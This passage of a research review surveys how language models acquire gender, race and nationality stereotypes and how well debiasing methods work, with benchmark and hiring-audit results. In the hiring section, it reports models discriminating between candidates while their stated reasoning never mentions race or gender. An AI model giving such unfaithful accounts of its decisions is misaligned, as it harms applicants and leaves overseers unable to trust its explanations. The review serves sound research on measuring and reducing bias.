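| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan | 55.3 | 61.4 |
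| Falcon+CC | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Falcon+CC, best 10% by a quality filter | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 10% by the same filter | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 3% by an educational filter | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Removing the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Removing Flan, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the physical appearance score. None of these overall changes is large compared with the statistical uncertainty, which is about 2.4 points either way for CrowS-Pairs. There is no sign that any single source contains most of the stereotypes. A quality filter that raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one collection lowered it for another.

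The educational filter is a possible exception. Keeping only the 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most highly for educational value lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, more than the uncertainty can explain. The StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, and only one model was trained on each mixture, so the result needs repeating. But it suggests that the kind of text selected may matter more than removing one website.

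### What post-training changes

After post-training, the overall CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B was unchanged, but its race score fell by 3.7 points, while its gender score rose by 3.4 and its nationality score by 4.6. The patching experiments measured the preference for stereotyped sentences in StereoSet more finely, as a difference in log-probability. For professions, this preference grew by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2.

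To see whether post-training had changed the mechanism, the researchers patched vectors between models. They hid the group's name from the post-trained model with noise, as before, but restored an internal vector from the base model instead of the post-trained model's own. This brought back about as much of the stereotyped preference as the model's own vector did, and patching from the post-trained model into the base model worked equally well. The layers and words that mattered were also much the same before and after post-training. Post-training had therefore left the earlier representation largely intact.

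This is less surprising given how little post-training had changed these models. The researchers compared the weights before and after post-training by cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The median was 0.995 for OLMo 2, 0.987 for Llama 3.2 and 0.9999 for Qwen2.5. Internal vectors from networks this similar should be nearly interchangeable for most purposes. More extensive post-training could have a different effect.

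### Whether debiasing belongs in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervening during pre-training. Their evidence that stereotypes originate there is good and agrees with other work. They cite a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, which found that pre-training is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler and colleagues, 2026) also traces bias from the pre-training data through to alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable. But the 780 checkpoints mostly provide evidence about where stereotypes come from, which is a separate question from where they can best be removed.

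The study did not test any debiasing method. It shows that the post-training these developers used barely changed the scores, but training designed to reduce stereotypes could still work. Methods that edit a finished model contradict the strong form of the conclusion. For example, LEACE and SPLICE removed most of the influence of stereotypes on whether Llama models predicted "he" or "she", without new pre-training.

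The choice of tests also favours the conclusion. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure the probability a model assigns to sentences such as the one about lazy Italians. Post-training mainly changes how a model answers people, and a model may learn to reject a stereotype when asked about it while still assigning the sentence a high probability, because people write such things. The researchers also tried BBQ, a test in which the model answers questions about people and should often reply that it can't tell. But the two smaller OLMo models tended to choose particular answer letters whatever the question, even after post-training, which pushed their bias scores towards zero. The study therefore has little evidence about whether post-training reduces bias in answers, where it would be most likely to help.

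Another limit is that most of the experiments used small models. The seed experiment used models with 410 million parameters, the tests of data mixtures used 1 billion, and the patching used 1 to 1.5 billion. Only the comparison over time included a model with 13 billion. Larger models learn more from context and can follow instructions about fairness more reliably, so the balance between the stages may differ for them.

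Although models learn these associations early, changing only the early text may not be enough. The associations stay stable partly because the model keeps training on text that contains them. Swapping pronouns late in Pythia's pre-training still reduced gender bias, so the associations had not become fixed. "Early" is also relative, since the first 6.8 percent of OLMo 2's pre-training covers 273 billion tokens, almost as much as Pythia's entire training run.

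The best support for intervening in pre-training is Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's finding that counterfactual augmentation hid gender in BERT-large far better when applied during pre-training than afterwards. But BERT is older and smaller than current models, and their measure also counts factual gender. A stronger test would apply the same intervention at each stage of a current model's training, with the same amount of edited text, and then check the model's answers about both nurses, whose gender is a stereotype, and queens, whose gender is a fact.

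## What removal changes in the behaviour of language models

Removing gender from a model's vectors helps people only if it changes what the model writes or decides. Earlier results leave it unclear whether this happens. For example, LEACE prevented every linear probe from detecting gender, but an occupation classifier regained about two thirds of its lost bias when researchers refitted it to the erased vectors.

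### Bias in vectors and bias in applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether the bias of word vectors rises and falls with the bias of an application built on them. They measured both, using WEAT for the vectors, then made the vectors more or less biased and measured both again. One method was to delete up to 5 percent of the training text, choosing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. The other was to move finished vectors, for instance by pulling "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper".

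The applications were a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, tested on WinoBias, and detectors of hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Across hundreds of models, no correlation between WEAT and application bias held for every task, language and type of vector. In the pronoun task, the two correlated moderately for word2vec but not significantly for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. For gender bias in Spanish hate-speech detection, no condition showed a positive correlation.

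The group did not test methods that subtract a gender direction, so the study provides no direct evidence about them. The group expected these methods to lower WEAT scores without changing how the applications behaved, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that the methods leave words in their old clusters.

Part of the mismatch arises because the two measures use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but there was still little or no correlation with hate-speech detection. Even with vectors that had a WEAT score of 0, F1 differed by about 10 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

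*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure of bias in representations correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same data set, but the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the measure was computed on WinoBias instead. The choice of measure also matters. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations from biographies, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less, though the comparison covered only five models. A score computed from vectors can therefore indicate bias in an application that uses similar words and text, but it is a poor guide to applications in general.

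### Lower bias scores from worse models

A debiasing method can also improve a bias score by damaging the model. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. One of these methods, SentenceDebias, extends the subtraction method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to sentence vectors. Another, Self-Debias, prompts the model for discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real answer, without changing the vectors.

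The table shows results for gender in GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Method | StereoSet score (ideal 50) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 64.0 | 35.3 |
| Extra dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 |

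SentenceDebias improved the bias score most but more than doubled the perplexity. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words would get a perfect 50, so a score may improve only because the model got worse. After SentenceDebias, GPT-2 still preferred a meaningful completion to an unrelated one 87.4 percent of the time, down from 91.0 percent, so it was far from random. On the religion questions in CrowS-Pairs, the method moved GPT-2's score from 62.9 to 35.2, which is farther from 50, but the test has only 105 pairs about religion.

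Self-Debias was the most consistent method, lowering the StereoSet scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion without changing their vectors.

After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, the debiased models did about as well on those tasks as the originals. Meade and colleagues suggest that this training lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed. A model could presumably relearn a stereotype in the same way.

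### Two tests of the same stereotype

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often rank models differently, even on gender alone. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) investigates why. An expert who did not know which test each sentence came from corrected or removed faulty pairs, such as one that contrasted a young grandfather with an old one. The expert also rewrote pairs so that only the gender differed. These changes reduced the set from 462 pairs to 410. The researchers then scored BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models, including debiased versions, on both tests. The rank correlation between the tests was 0.33 with the original sentences and 0.45 with the corrected ones.

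Much of the remaining disagreement came from the subject matter. StereoSet deals mostly with personality traits, as in "He's a brute, just like a typical male", whereas CrowS-Pairs deals more with behaviour, such as whose duty it is to wash the dishes. When the researchers balanced the tests across components of gender stereotypes such as these, the correlation rose to 0.67. A method that works on one test may therefore have reduced stereotypes about women's personalities but not about their behaviour. All the models in this comparison fill gaps in text, so the result may not apply to chat models.

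### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

A model may associate a group with a trait without using that association in its decisions. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* with Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, guessed people's status from their surnames alone by dividing 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. The models also scored applicants whose records were identical apart from the name, for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

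Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, with a difference of up to 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. But surnames barely affected the applicants' scores. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The only nominally significant effect was about that size and occurred in Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations between surnames and status (7 points). Across the models, the correlation between the strength of this association and the surnames' effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

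Eight models are too few to rule out a link, and the study measured associations from the models' answers rather than their vectors. The decisions were also simple, with four clear kinds of evidence about each applicant, so a model that is fair in such a test may not be fair in a more realistic one.

### Hiring decisions with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found exactly this problem in hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Models then had to say whether to interview the candidate, and the gap is the difference between two groups in the share accepted. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias:

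- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning about legal consequences
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions
- several paragraphs on fair hiring

With short prompts, the race gap averaged 2 points or less in all four open models tested. Longer prompts added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's page, the gap rose to about 12 points in Mistral Small 24B and 10 in Gemma-3 12B. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 7 to 9 points. These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and there were usually smaller gaps in favour of women. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page did not remove the pattern.

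Asking commercial models to explain their reasoning before they answered reduced the average race gap to 4 points or less. When the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10 percent of candidates, the gap rose to between 7 and 8 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but changed little in GPT-4o. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet gave neither as a reason even for 63 résumés on which it reversed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

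A later audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), suggests that the direction of such gaps depends on the model's generation. It compared 14 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on 24,024 paired job applications each. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female names. A correction of fixed size and direction could therefore make some models worse.

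### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise race and gender inside the four open models. To find the directions, they used artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study and averaged the internal vectors for each group. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided every number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u. They then computed the midpoint b between the two groups' average projections onto u and changed every internal vector v to

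v − (v · u − b) u

If the average projection is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the edit sets every vector's projection to the midpoint, 2. The program does this for race and gender at every layer and every token. Setting the projection to zero is simpler and worked for two of the models in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit does not meet LEACE's condition. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts the direction u, so the groups' averages can still differ afterwards. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) before the edit and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u is parallel to (2, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8) after the edit. A probe might still detect race from this difference, but the study aimed to make decisions fairer, whether or not the models still represented race.

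The table shows race gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four warnings. A positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's page | With Meta's page, after the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
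| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit removed most of the race gap in every model. It also worked when the résumé contained no name but mentioned a college. Candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, had an advantage of up to 7.6 points over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this gap to about 2 points or less. The researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction, so this is good evidence that the direction represents race more generally and not only particular names.

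Averaging makes the remaining gaps look smaller, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In Mistral, the edit left a gap of 3.2 points in favour of White candidates with one warning and 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates with another. The largest remaining gap with any single warning was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. Mistral's average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points, a smaller drop than in its race gap.

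The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. It made Gemma-3 12B more lenient, raising its acceptance rate from 48 percent of White and 59 percent of Black candidates to 67 percent of both. In Mistral, it closed the gap by lowering the rate for Black candidates from 46 to 33 percent, while the rate for White candidates fell from 34 to 33 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but then each model's new rate should lie between its old rates for the two groups, and neither does. The study has no independent judgement of who deserved an interview, so it cannot show whether either model's decisions became more accurate.

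The edited models still received the warnings, so the results show that warnings plus the edit work better than warnings alone, not how the edit by itself compares with prompting.

### Neurons for masculine, feminine and neutral text

Hiring is a yes-or-no decision. In free text, a model also has to choose words, and it may need a neutral option such as "they". You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to masculine, feminine and neutral text in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each neuron and category, they computed the standardised difference

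d = (average activity for the category − average for the other two) / √(mean of the two variances)

They combined this with two similar measures and assigned a neuron to a category only if it clearly favoured that category. On the larger of their two data sets, most of these neurons were in the first three layers.

The researchers tested the neurons by asking each model to rewrite sentences in feminine, masculine or neutral form while switching off the neurons for the other two forms. On the larger data set, this raised the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites by 0.17 percentage points and the share of neutral words in its neutral rewrites by 0.22 points. If sentences are about 20 words long, the increase in neutral words is one extra word in every 20 to 25 sentences. In the other three tests of neutral rewriting, the share of neutral words stayed the same or fell.

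An older way of selecting neurons raised the share of neutral words in that Qwen test by 5.81 points, with hardly any change in gendered words, but lowered the share of neutral words in the other three tests. You et al. consider their method more precise because it usually changes the other categories less, but this is partly because it changes everything less.

Human judges saw a larger benefit, with the share of rewrites in the requested form rising from 86 to 97 percent on average. The share that kept the original meaning fell by an average of 2.75 points, but the two judges disagreed. For one, it rose from 98 to 100 percent, and for the other it fell from 93.4 to 85.9 percent. The experiment shows that the neurons affect gendered wording when someone asks for a particular form, but it does not test whether a model would call fewer nurses "she" without such a request.

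### Adding a stereotype in order to remove it

A stereotype may be hard to locate because a model expresses it only faintly or inconsistently. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) therefore made it stronger first. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary to stand for an imaginary country, and used another model to write 500 short texts in which the country's people were, for example, always late. They then trained the new token's vector on these texts and left the rest of the model unchanged.

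Next, they put questions to the model about the imaginary country and about real ones. For each attention head, they computed how much it favoured the stereotyped answer over the other:

contribution = logit of stereotyped answer − logit of other answer

where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and the program counts only the part that comes from that head. They then switched off the heads with the highest average contributions and asked about countries to which people really apply the stereotype.

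The table shows another language model's ratings of how strongly the answers expressed five such stereotypes, from 0 (not at all) to 3. In both columns with head removal, the tested model also received the prompt from the "prompt alone" column, which asks it to avoid stereotypes.

| Model | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and head removal, no added token | Prompt and head removal, with added token |
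|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt. In Llama 3.1, for example, the score fell by 0.63 with the prompt alone and by another 0.10 with the full method. The added token helped find better heads in three models but not in Gemma or Mistral. In Gemma, the full method cancelled the benefit of the prompt. Islam and colleagues suggest that Gemma's earlier safety training made the right heads harder to find.

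To see whether the method worked on new stereotypes, the group switched off the heads for all the trained stereotypes together and tested 45 others, such as "Americans are overweight". In every model except Gemma, the score fell from 0.54–0.61 to 0.04–0.07. The prompt alone did as well in Llama 3.2 and nearly as well in Mistral, but the full method was clearly better in Llama 3.1 (0.07 against 0.17) and Qwen3 (0.04 against 0.18). All the examples concern nationalities, so the result does not show that the method would work for gender or race.

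A low score can also mean that the model avoided the question. Asked to continue a sentence about what people in Germany drink a lot of, the edited Mistral replied that people everywhere have a wide range of experiences. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about 3 points on average and 8 at most.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The main alternatives to editing a model's internals are prompting and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared four prompting methods and four fine-tuning methods on seven chat models in *BiasFreeBench*. From one data set, BBQ, they used only questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as whether a colleague who jogs or one who uses a wheelchair is more productive. The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype, either by choosing the other person or by declining to choose.

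Three of the prompting methods used a warning about bias, a request to revise the first answer, or an instruction to reason step by step. In the fourth, the model rewrote the question before answering it. The researchers fine-tuned the model either on anti-stereotyped answers alone or through preference training, which teaches it to prefer those answers to stereotyped ones. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model, calculates how the copy's weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Safe RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless.

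| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Warning about bias | 52.6 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Revising the answer | 82.7 | 58.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 |
| Rewriting the question | 95.5 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning step by step | 82.8 | 87.2 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Training on anti-stereotyped answers | 52.1 | 44.4 | 40.3 | – |
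| Preference training | 58.6 | 43.4 | 45.9 | – |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 64.6 | 47.3 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 38.8 | – | – |

Prompting usually worked better than training, and its advantage grew with model size. In long conversations, a simple warning also worked, but rewriting the question helped much less. The task vector was the best training method on BBQ, but it seriously damaged general ability. Llama's accuracy on a two-option test of cause and effect fell from 94 to 60 percent, where guessing would score 50. Preference training had little effect on general ability, and training on gender alone reduced other kinds of bias almost as much as training on all of them.

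The prompt named only the two people and asked the model to choose one. A model that picked at random would score 50, so the untreated models in the table were close to chance. A model that always declined to choose would score 100, so much of the improvement may come from learning to decline. The benchmark leaves out answerable questions, so a model that declines those too would lose no points. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because its training examples taught models to give anti-stereotyped answers rather than to say that the information was missing.

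Xu and colleagues did not test concept erasure or any other edit to internal vectors, so their results cannot show whether prompting is better than removal. Their results also do not contradict the hiring study. A prompt can get a model to answer that it lacks information, but a recruiter's model has to accept or reject each candidate. In that setting, warnings often failed once the researchers added details about a real company.

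The evidence on editing a model's internals comes entirely from open models, because such edits require access to vectors or weights that companies rarely give to outsiders. Karvonen and Marks edited four open models but used only prompts on the commercial ones. Islam and colleagues edited five open models, You and colleagues edited two, and the tests of SPLICE on language models used Llama. BiasFreeBench included one commercial model, GPT-4o mini, and tested it only with prompts. Ordinary post-training barely changed stereotype scores in the open models that Yahia and colleagues studied, but commercial developers may use different methods. Currently, only the developers of the most widely used models can test whether an internal edit would reduce bias in those models and what side effects it would have.
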